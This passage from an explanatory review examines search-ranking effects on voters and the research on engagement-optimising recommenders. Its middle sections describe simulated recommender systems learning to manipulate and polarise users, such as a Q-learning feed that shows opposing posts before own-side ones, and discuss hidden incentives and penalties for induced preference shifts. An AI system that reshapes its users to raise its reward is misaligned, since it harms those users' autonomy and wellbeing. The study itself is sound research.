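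Brown also compared the results with a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, which did measure voting. Its most effective message raised turnout by 0.4%, and he thought this made Epstein's larger estimates implausible. The comparison is loose, because the Facebook messages urged people to vote, while a search ranking influences whom they vote for, and seeing one reminder is much less exposure than spending five minutes reading about a candidate. Still, the Facebook result illustrates how small effects tend to become when researchers measure behaviour.

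Epstein and Robertson also didn't ask anyone again a day or a week later, so their argument that repeated exposure would make the change last is still a prediction.

### Whether the order or the reading changes minds

The 2015 experiments cannot separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of seeing mostly one side, because almost everything on the first page of a biased list supports the same side. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order by using a short list with equal numbers of results for and against.

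The final sample was 364 people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten search results, five on each side, and had to spend at least two minutes exploring them. One version of the list mixed the two sides, another leaned moderately to one side, and the most biased placed all five results for one side above all five for the other. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses.

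The three versions did not differ significantly in how far people's opinions moved. About 70% of participants changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale, and the average change was 1.06 points. In a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did.

This result is weaker than it first appears because the researchers changed how they measured the outcome. They had planned to record the direction of each person's movement but analysed only its size, because half of the rankings leaned towards each side and movements in opposite directions might cancel out. But size alone can miss a real effect. Suppose half the people in one group move up a point and half move down a point, while everyone in another group moves up a point. The average size of the movement is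 one point in both groups, although only the second group shows a push in one direction.

When Draws and colleagues looked at direction, they found signs of an influence. In the most biased version, people who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support, while those who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points towards opposition (p = 0.01). They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it best matches the claim about search rankings.

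The clicks suggest that the ranking influenced people by changing which pages they read. In the same version, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive when the supportive results came first, compared with 32% when they came last. Across the whole experiment, people tended to move towards the side they had read more of, with a correlation of 0.34. The 77 participants who read equal numbers of pages from each side showed no tendency to follow the ranking.

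An exposure effect therefore seems the better explanation, although the evidence for it is only exploratory. Participants chose which pages to open, and someone already warming to zoos might have opened more pages in favour of them. Draws and colleagues found no link between people's initial views and the side they read, which makes this less likely. Their sample was also lopsided, with 209 people answering the question about obesity and only nine answering the one about zoos.

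A candidate at the bottom of the results loses votes under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If exposure is responsible, a search engine could prevent most of the effect by balancing the first page, and which side came first would matter much less. The exposure explanation also fits the British experiment by Epstein and colleagues, in which the shift disappeared when pages for Cameron and Miliband alternated.

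*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) describes the search engine manipulation effect as a tendency to trust the majority view among the results. It also cites evidence that people answer factual questions more accurately when the results favour correct information and less accurately when they favour wrong information. Draws and colleagues cite studies by other groups that found similar shifts on vaccination and medical treatments. The evidence for the general effect therefore doesn't come only from Epstein's work.

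Estimates of the search effect's size in elections come almost entirely from the original researchers. There seems to be no independent repeat of their experiments that uses real candidates and asks about voting, and recent work has turned to newer formats. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested 2,004 American adults on four health topics, but randomised the search results so that their order would not affect the outcome. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) studies results pages alongside AI-generated podcasts.

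### People who already have an opinion

Epstein's group and Draws's team both chose participants without firm views. Rankings may have less influence on people who already have an opinion, since two experiments from 2024 found that they behave differently.

Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, studied 1,321 people with a view on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networking sites. Each person ran three searches in a row and had to open at least three results each time. Biased pages put results that agreed with the person's view at the top, while other pages were balanced or put opposing results first. The researchers varied how many of the three searches were biased, and which ones.

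Neither the number of biased searches nor their position made a significant difference to opinions overall. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's views became about 0.8 points less extreme on average, with nearly all of the change coming after the first search. The scale may partly explain this, because many participants started near one end, where they had little room to become more extreme. Wang and Liu did find differences among people who described themselves as less open to opposing views, but some of those groups had as few as 19 people.

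Since the biased pages agreed with what people already thought, the experiment mainly tested whether a ranking entrenches an opinion. It provides less evidence about whether a ranking can win over an opponent, though the clicks offer some. When opposing results took only the top three places, people opened 5.3 pages in the first search, compared with 4.0 on a balanced page, and went further down the list, probably to find pages they agreed with. When opposing results filled the top six places, people opened 3.6 pages and went no further down than on a balanced page, so the stronger slant did not lead them to look for pages they agreed with.

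In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) analysed data from 257 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Each person saw a ranking of 40 search results that leaned either slightly or heavily against their view. Some also saw labels marking each result as for, against or neutral. People could type their own queries and stop after one minute.

The heavier slant led people to read proportionally more of the opposing side, so the ranking still influenced what they opened. But 49 participants, or 19%, opened nothing. About two-thirds of them had the heavily slanted pages, so roughly a quarter of the people in that condition probably opened nothing, compared with about an eighth in the other. Cau and Tintarev suspect a backfire effect, in which people reject material because it challenges them. Boredom could explain some of it, because participants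 were doing a short paid task with nothing at stake. The results also concern clicks rather than opinions, so they do not show whether reading the opposing pages changed anyone's mind.

If many committed voters leave a page hostile to their views without reading it, a biased ranking could move only those who stay. Epstein's calculations partly allow for this by counting only undecided voters. His harder problem is estimating how many voters who call themselves undecided lean strongly enough to skip pages they dislike.

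### Whether Google slants its results

An experiment with an invented search engine shows what a company could do, but Epstein's best-known claims are about what Google has done. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that Google alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Reason reports that in earlier testimony he gave a range of 2.6 to 10.4 million for 2016.

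For the 2016 estimate, Epstein recruited 95 people in 24 states and recorded the results they got from Google, Bing and Yahoo for search terms he considered neutral, such as "Hillary's health plan". He found a lean towards Clinton in all ten positions on Google's first page, but not on the other two search engines. He then combined that lean with the shifts from his laboratory experiments to estimate how many votes it could have shifted.

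The estimate rests on several weak assumptions. Only 21 of the 95 people called themselves undecided, although the calculation is about undecided voters. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory effect applies in a campaign and lasts until election day. Epstein told Reason that he had never claimed to know that the same level of bias was present nationwide. Without that knowledge, 2.6 million is what might have happened if the whole country had seen similar results, and it can't serve as the "rock bottom minimum" he called it before the Senate.

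His monitoring has since grown. By the end of 2023 he reported using the computers of more than 13,000 registered voters in all 50 states. That largely answers the complaint about sample size, but more data alone cannot show whether slanted results change votes or why the results are slanted.

A ranking can favour one side without anyone at the company wanting it to, so the reason matters. Epstein's study of three Californian congressional races in 2018 is an example. The Los Angeles Times reported in *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* that he collected 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters and calculated that Google's results had won over 35,455 people for the Democrats. Large news organisations dominated Google's results, while conservative sites such as Breitbart appeared more often on Yahoo and Bing. Epstein thought Breitbart should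 have ranked higher because of its heavy traffic, and he suspected a blacklist. Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, objected to the idea that a search engine should balance well-resourced newsrooms with what she called disinformation sites.

People disagree about what a fair search ranking would look like, and any measurement of bias depends on the standard chosen. Google was biased against Breitbart if rankings should reflect popularity, but the same results might be fair, or even too generous to some of the sites near the top, if they should reflect reliability.

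Google denies the charge and has called Epstein's work "nothing more than a poorly constructed conspiracy theory". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a congressional committee in December 2018 that the company had investigated the findings and considered the method flawed. Google says that it ranks news by timeliness, relevance and authority without regard to politics, and that trying to sway elections would be corporate suicide. Independent audits are valuable because Google has an obvious interest in saying this.

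Those audits give Epstein some support on the direction of the lean but not on its cause or consequences. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of news searches about the 2020 American elections, reviews earlier audits and finds evidence of a modest left lean in Google's results and a concentration on a few news sources. It also concludes that fears that personalised results trap people in one viewpoint are overstated, because search engines can increase the variety of sources people read. This weakens Epstein's suggestion that a company could send slanted results only to susceptible voters, at least as an account of what happens now. Personalisation may vary by subject, since *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) reports tailoring in searches about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

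There is less independent evidence on search suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types, than on search results. Epstein presented the Senate with screenshots from the summer of 2016 as evidence that Google suppressed negative suggestions about Clinton. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) says suggestions are underrepresented in current research on fairness and bias, so his claim about them is harder to check than his claim about results.

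Jacob Shapiro, the Princeton political scientist who edited the 2015 paper for its journal, told the Los Angeles Times that people should be asking how to find out how much such effects matter. For Google's real results, that would mean randomly changing the rankings voters see and measuring how they vote. Only Google could do this on a large scale, and the experiment would itself interfere with an election.

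### What people type into the search box

Users contribute to the slant of search results through their queries, but all these estimates treat the search engine as the source. Someone who types "why cell phone radiation is unsafe" has asked for one side of the argument and will probably get it, even from a ranking with no political or commercial bias.

Most of the experiments were designed so that participants' choice of query couldn't affect their results. Wang and Liu used a fixed set of results whatever the query. Draws and colleagues let participants pick one of 14 queries to make the task feel realistic, but the choice had no effect on what they saw. About 82% picked neutral wording, while 12% picked a query in favour of the claim and 7% one against it. In real use, nearly a fifth of those people would have skewed their own results before any ranking bias took effect.

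Studies that let people search freely have found mixed results on whether searching improves their beliefs. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports several experiments in which people judged news stories, some after looking for more information online. In the first, searching made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate a true story as true and 5.7 points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true, so it barely improved their ability to tell the two apart. A plausible reason for the increased belief in false stories is that someone who searches for a phrase from one tends to find other pages that repeat it.

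The benefit for true stories was 4.7 points in an experiment run months after the articles appeared, but only about 2 points, and not statistically significant, when people searched after judging the story. People may be less willing to revise a judgement once they have committed to it.

*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found the opposite for false beliefs about South Korea and Zainichi Koreans (ethnic Koreans living in Japan). Searching reduced belief in the misinformation on average, even when the researchers told people to look for support for what they already thought. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it. The results may differ from those of the news experiments because an old, much-discussed falsehood has usually attracted corrections, while a new one may not have.

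Searching also made participants feel more negatively towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, even as their factual beliefs became more accurate. Whether these searches would have seemed a success or a failure therefore depends on whether only factual beliefs or only feelings were measured.

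## The case that optimising for engagement rewards changing the user

Unlike a search ranking, a feed selects items for the same person day after day, so if today's items change that person's tastes, they will respond differently to tomorrow's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that software that maximises engagement can therefore increase it by making its users more predictable.

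### Why predictable users bring more clicks

Russell argues that engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective and leave it to find the best way of achieving it, which goes wrong when the objective omits something people care about. Social media is a leading example in his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A company sets a system to maximise clicks and expects it to find items that suit each person. But the items also affect what the person likes. If some tastes bring more clicks than others, the system can raise the total by moving people towards those tastes, as well as by finding them better videos. In his 2021 Reith Lecture for the BBC, quoted in New Statesman (2021), Russell said that the algorithms had learned to do this "by making the user more predictable".

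A feed can get more clicks from a user whose choices are predictable, because it controls what the user sees. Suppose Anna clicks on half of the cooking videos and half of the gardening videos she is shown. Any mix of the two will average one click for every two videos. Ben clicks on 90% of cooking videos and 10% of gardening videos. His average across the two subjects is the same as Anna's, but a feed that shows him only cooking gets nine clicks for every ten videos. Changing Anna's tastes to match Ben's would therefore let the feed raise her clicks by 80%.

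Russell adds that people with extreme preferences seem to be more predictable, which would make extremism profitable. Reasoning about incentives cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how people behave. A committed partisan may click reliably on one side's posts, but may also tire of them or leave for a more partisan site. Russell is confident that such systems will learn to manipulate people, but he is more cautious about polarisation, saying that the effect "may be contributing" to it. The source he cites is an article he co-wrote for Wired, which called for algorithms to be tested in trials, as new drugs are.

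The argument also applies outside politics. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* argues that software benefits from steering the user whenever its reward depends on what the user does. Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two further reasons why some tastes might produce more engagement than others. There may be more content that satisfies them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

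### When changing a user pays

A few symbols make the argument exact. Let h_t be the user's state at visit t, meaning whatever interests, opinions and moods affect the response. The system shows an item, a_t, and the expected reward r_t is the chance that a user in that state clicks on it. The item may also alter the user, so the next state depends on both the old state and the item:

h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t).

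The total reward over T visits is

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T.

Short-horizon optimisation picks the item with the highest r_t at each visit and ignores f. Long-horizon optimisation picks items to maximise R, so any effect of today's item on tomorrow's user enters the calculation.

The user's state is hidden because the system records only behaviour, as with the man who watched chess videos. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who click on the same articles about student politics, one because he is interested and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The interested student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

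Suppose a system chooses between two items. A user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, and seeing it changes nothing. The user clicks on item B with probability 0.3 for the first five showings, and with probability 0.8 after that, having acquired a taste for it. Over T visits, A brings an expected 0.5T clicks. If T is at least 5, B brings an expected 5 × 0.3 + (T − 5) × 0.8 = 0.8T − 2.5 clicks.

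| Visits | Expected clicks from A | Expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.5 |

From the ninth visit on, always showing B has produced more total clicks than always showing A. Each of the first five showings of B gets 0.2 fewer clicks on average than A would, a total loss of one click. Each later showing gets 0.3 more, so four of them more than make up the loss. A system that considers only the next click compares A's 0.5 with B's 0.3 and chooses A every time.

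Many long-horizon systems also discount the future, counting each visit as worth a fixed fraction, γ, of the one before. In this example, B is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.83, even if the user keeps returning forever. A system can therefore take future visits into account and still not change the user.

The sums are the same whether B is conspiracy theories or opera. They also leave out how the system would learn that B improves with repetition. That requires data from people who have seen B at least six times, so the incentive can exist without any system learning to act on it.

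Kasirzadeh and Evans build this distinction into their definition of user tampering. They trace how a recommendation can lead to reward. In the intended route, the item suits the user and the user clicks. In another, the item changes the user's hidden opinions, which then affect later clicks. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward by that second route. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations never changed anyone. The long-horizon system above meets this test, because it would choose A if B's click rate stayed at 0.3 however often the user saw it.

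### A system that learned to polarise

Several researchers have used small simulations to test whether learning systems discover strategies that change the user. Each simulated user was a few lines of code, and the researchers wrote the rules for how it reacted. The results therefore show what an algorithm will do if people react according to those rules, but not whether people do.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed with three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each of the five simulated users had a set probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They also made users on the left and right more likely to click on posts from their own side each time they saw a post from the opposing side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. They based this on research by Christopher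 Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each possible action in each situation. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user and received one point per click.

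For users on the left and right, the system learned a strategy with three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist posts and posts from the user's own side, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which few of them clicked on. In the second half, it showed posts from their own side, which they now responded to more often. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom posts could not polarise. The same phases appeared with new users who were not included in its training.

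If the strong left user saw 30 left-wing posts, they would be expected to click on 12. Suppose seven right-wing posts were enough to raise their click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the maximum of 75%. Showing those seven posts and then 23 left-wing ones would bring about 18 clicks. Even if the change took 16 right-wing posts, the total would still be slightly higher than 12, not counting the posts needed to learn which side the user was on.

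A much cruder recommender did nearly as well. It showed random posts for the first ten recommendations and then used only the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learning system kept converging on polarisation even though a policy that didn't aim at it earned similar rewards. But about three of those ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarised its users somewhat. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a feed could earn without changing users' opinions.

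The simulation's main weakness is that the researchers built in both a way for the system to polarise users and a reward for doing so. They acknowledge this, describing their model of polarisation as greatly simplified. But the system found its strategy without being told to find out a user's politics or to give up clicks early for more clicks later.

### Selection can bring in an incentive that training left out

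A natural precaution is to train systems only on immediate responses. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail when an outside process selects among several versions of a system. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data, such as when a feed alters its users' tastes. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive were absent.

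One of their tests was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a full point to the next round, the same kind of trade-off as showing item B. The learner's objective was only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary versions almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. Many copies of a learner run side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward, because the selection step favoured copies that happened to be collecting the benefits of past cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent selection made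 cooperation more likely.

Selection was not always necessary. In three of five runs, a one-step Q-learning system running alone came to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that has been cooperating usually starts the next round with the extra point, so cooperation and high scores occur together in its data. From this correlation, the learner can wrongly estimate that cooperating raises its score immediately.

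The researchers also simulated a news site. Each article increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. A simple network learned to predict clicks, with or without selection among 20 copies of the network. With selection, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also moved further and the mix of readers changed more. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated. Selection caused extra change only among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and it reduced change among less accurate ones.

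That experiment also distinguishes two ways an audience can become more predictable. Individuals may change, or those who are hard to predict may leave. A company that looked only at average behaviour could conclude that users had changed their views when moderates had left.

One proposed remedy was to move the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner that gave up reward in one copy to gain more later would no longer be there to benefit. This "context swapping" largely worked in the simple tests, but not on the simulated news site.

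### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies should estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method starts from ordinary logs, which record the items each user saw and the one the user chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current tastes. A fixed rule, the choice model, then converts those tastes into a probability for each item on the next screen. If u represents the user's tastes and x an item's features, the probability of choosing the item is proportional to

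(how common the item is on the screen) × e^(β × match between u and x).

β describes how consistently the person follows those tastes. When β is zero, taste has no effect on the choice, and when it is high, the person nearly always chooses the best match. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers give the network a real history, let the new recommender pick the next screen, and simulate the user's choice. They add that screen and choice to the history and repeat, updating the estimated tastes each time. The forecast depends on the choice model being roughly right, since logs never record tastes directly. Logs from many different recommenders also help, because the network has to predict responses to screens unlike those it has seen.

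The next problem is deciding which changes should count against a recommender. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes that designers are prepared to trust, rather than trying to define bad changes. They treat large departures from safe shifts as a warning. One reference point they propose is no change at all from the user's initial tastes. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which they call a natural preference shift.

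The penalty works by scoring each chosen item three times: against the user's present tastes, against the initial tastes, and against the tastes that a random feed would have produced. Suppose a feed has turned a reader of local news into a follower of celebrity gossip. A gossip story scores well against her present tastes but badly against the other two, so the system gains less from having changed her. With weights ν₁ and ν₂, which the researchers set equal to one another and to the weight on present tastes, the objective is

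score with present tastes + ν₁ × score with initial tastes + ν₂ × score with random-feed tastes.

Their test also used simulated users, who tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see, an idea from economics. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their tastes were at either of two points on the possible range, which builds Russell's premise about predictability into the simulation. They then compared systems that maximised the immediate score with systems that used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over a longer period.

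| System | Present tastes | Initial tastes | Random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and moved almost everyone's tastes to the same place. By the end it was choosing items that users would, on balance, not have liked at the start. The immediate system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system kept tastes much closer to both reference points.

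Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies whose income depends on engagement would accept that voluntarily. The drop was about 14% in a more realistic version, where the system trained on users simulated by the network instead of the "true" ones.

In that version, the forecasts also underestimated how far the unpenalised long-horizon system had moved people. The network gave that system a combined score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. The network still ranked it well below the penalised system, so the forecasts would have revealed the problem.

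Both reference points are crude. Penalising every departure from initial tastes discourages a feed from introducing people to new things, and a random feed also influences people. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. Deciding which changes are wrong is a separate question about when influence becomes manipulation.

### Feeds that change people with no incentive to do so

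A system can change a user's tastes even when it has no incentive to do so. Suppose that A is unavailable for five visits, so the one-step system choosing between A and B can only show B. By the time A comes back, the user has acquired a taste for B and clicks on it 80% of the time, so the system keeps showing it. This is a feedback loop in which recommendations affect tastes, tastes affect clicks, and clicks affect the next recommendations.

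Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a simple model. Let μ_t(a) be a user's interest in item a at time t. A positive number means that the user is more likely than not to click. After each showing,

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) if the user clicks, and

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) − δ(a) if the user does not.

The number δ(a) is the size of the step. The model converts an interest of 0.5 to a 62% chance of a click. With a step of 0.01, that interest rises 62% of the time and falls 38% of the time, so it grows by about 0.0024 per showing on average. At an interest of 2, the chance of a click is 88% and the average growth about 0.0076. Growth speeds up as interest rises, and an interest that starts below zero tends to fall in the same way.

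Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 rounds, comparing five ways of choosing the five items shown in each round. The user's interests drifted under all five methods, but most slowly under random selection, because it spread showings across the whole list. Three of the methods favoured items the user liked or seemed to like. Under these, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items, even though none of the three was designed to change the user.

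Drift was fastest under the remaining method, which picked the items with the largest δ. In this model, those items bring the most clicks in the long run. So the same simulated user changes whether or not the system has an incentive to change them, but changes faster when the system optimises for long-run engagement.

The conclusion depends on clicks reinforcing interest. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item runs to an extreme, but their equation implies this only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, as it was for about half of their items, a click slightly reduces the user's interest, as with a song heard too often, and interest tends to return towards zero. Interests also did not run to extremes when the stock of items grew fast enough and the system either picked items at random or always tried new ones first.

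Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats every item as unrelated to the rest, whereas real recommenders infer from one cookery video that a user may like another. Their own model represents users and items by lists of features. They assume that a user likes a well-matched item slightly more than the system predicts, and a badly matched item slightly less. When extra clicks on a well-matched item lead the system to raise its estimate, the user's liking rises above the new estimate too, and the cycle repeats. They prove that this process has no stable resting point. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that users' real preferences are always more extreme than the prediction, which would not hold for people whose tastes are settled.

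The paper, whose authors included Facebook researchers, also reports an experiment on a large video recommender. Reducing people's exposure to potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. Amplifying a taste therefore did not produce the most engagement in that case, which complicates the assumption that engagement and restraint always conflict.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

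An obvious objection to Russell's argument is that many feeds optimise only for the short term. X's ranking formula, for example, scores each post by the viewer's likely responses to that post alone, so it would rank item A higher. The formula may still promote posts that provoke angry replies, but that can happen even if the user never changes.

But large companies have used longer horizons too. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Horizon, a reinforcement-learning platform that Facebook described in 2018, as evidence that social networks had begun to adopt these methods. Carroll and colleagues point to work led by YouTube, Meta and others between 2019 and 2022, which they say significantly improved real-world performance. They also report a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement. This evidence is old by the industry's standards, but it shows that long-horizon recommendation has been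 used outside simulations.

Reinforcement learning systems differ in how much room they have to change users, depending partly on how far ahead they plan and what they control. A system that plans over the next ten minutes of viewing gains little from cultivating a taste that takes a month to develop. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020), one of the Facebook papers that Kasirzadeh and Evans cite, concerns how often to deliver recommendations, not which opinions or subjects to show people.

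Companies can also introduce a long horizon without building one into the software. Platforms commonly try a new version of a feed on some users, compare them with other users, and keep whichever version performs better. Suppose the current version favours item A, the new one favours item B, and neither plans ahead. If the company counts clicks over eight visits, the current version gets more per user, 4.0 to 3.9, but if it counts them over nine, the new version leads by 4.7 to 4.5. About 800 users in each group, very few for a large platform, would usually be enough to detect the difference at nine visits. The engineers would see only that people with the new version clicked more, and might reasonably conclude that it suited them better.

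This resembles the selection step in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, except that product managers do the selecting instead of population-based training. The pressure is probably weaker in practice. Their algorithm selected among copies repeatedly, while a company compares a limited number of versions, most of which differ for reasons unrelated to changing anyone's tastes. But companies run such tests for years, and judging versions by whether people still use the service months later makes the time horizon much longer.

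Longer tests can also work in users' favour. Clickbait that wins a one-day test may lose over three months because disappointed people stop coming back. Users can also resist in ways that the simulations mostly leave out, such as pressing "not interested" or refusing to click on things they would rather see less of. But a test of long-run retention rewards any change in users that keeps them returning, including a new hobby or a new grievance.

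Russell's argument is strong because it doesn't depend on malice or unusual technology. It requires only a measure of success that users' later behaviour can improve, and a system or company that selects for it. Its weakness is that f, the amount by which a real recommendation changes a real person, is unknown, so each simulation had to invent a value for it. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

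## The case that feeds mostly follow tastes people already have

Researchers who have studied real viewing records tend to doubt that recommendations change people much. They think most people come to a platform with their interests and politics already formed. Viewers subscribe to channels, search for subjects and follow links from other sites, and the recommender then offers more of the same. This is called the demand-side view because it explains what people watch by what they want.

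Counting clicks on recommendations cannot test whether feeds mostly follow tastes people already have. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. In a simple count, that visit is credited to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. By such counts, recommendations account for roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity, but their true effect could be much smaller. To measure it, researchers need to know what the same person would have done without the recommendations.

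### Copying a viewer, then letting YouTube choose

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied the problem using automated accounts, or bots. They took 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos, each sequence watched by a real person, from the desktop browsing records of a large panel of Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 of the sequences, the person watched almost only centrist news. In the other 93, the person watched far-right channels. The researchers deliberately oversampled far-right viewing because it made up only about 1% of the records.

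For each sequence, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same watch history for all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always opened the top video in the sidebar, another opened a random sidebar video, and the third opened a random video from the homepage.

The researchers scored every video by the political lean of its channel and compared what the bots watched with what the person had watched. If the bots that followed recommendations watched more partisan videos than the person, the recommender was pushing towards partisanship, and if they watched less partisan ones, it was pulling towards the centre. Suppose a man's own next 60 videos average 0.15, on a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers are further right, and the sidebar bot's videos average 0.08.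 The researchers would attribute the 0.07 difference to the man's preferences.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The baseline gap in partisanship scores was 0.029 for bots that followed the top sidebar video, 0.016 for those that followed random sidebar videos and 0.047 for those that followed the homepage. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08, which is roughly a typical video's distance from neutral. The gap was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among a person's first 60, so thirty such videos would add 0.06 to 0.09. A separate test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

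In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly recommendations respond when a viewer changes course. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had never watched far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. This is reassuring for viewers who have lost interest in such videos, but it doesn't help those who keep clicking on them.

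The main comparison is weak because people built up their viewing histories while using YouTube normally, with recommendations on the screen, so the histories don't show what they would have watched without recommendations. The experiment therefore compares viewing guided entirely by YouTube with viewing guided by both YouTube and the person. If someone always picks the angriest of 20 recommended videos, a bot choosing at random from the same 20 will usually watch more moderate ones. Under this method, the difference would count as an effect of his preferences, even though YouTube had recommended every video he watched.

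### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) linked browsing records to surveys to study what kind of person watches extreme videos and how they get there. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

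Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Most views came from people who subscribed to the channel or to a similar one. Nearly half of the visits to extremist videos came directly from other websites, although YouTube has said that its recommendations drive 70% of all watch time.

Many participants had answered questions about race and sex in 2018, two years earlier, and those who had expressed the most hostility towards women watched far more of this material. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after controlling for hostility towards women, and the two were closely related. These estimates are uncertain because so few people watch heavily,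 and 0.6% of a sample this size is about seven people.

Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", cases in which a recommendation led someone to more extreme material than they had sought out. They started with every recommendation participants followed to an alternative or extremist video, and added conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
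|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. The definition is strict and would exclude someone who had subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, according to Hosseinmardi and colleagues, so if the sample represented them well, even 1% would be 2.5 million people in about five months.

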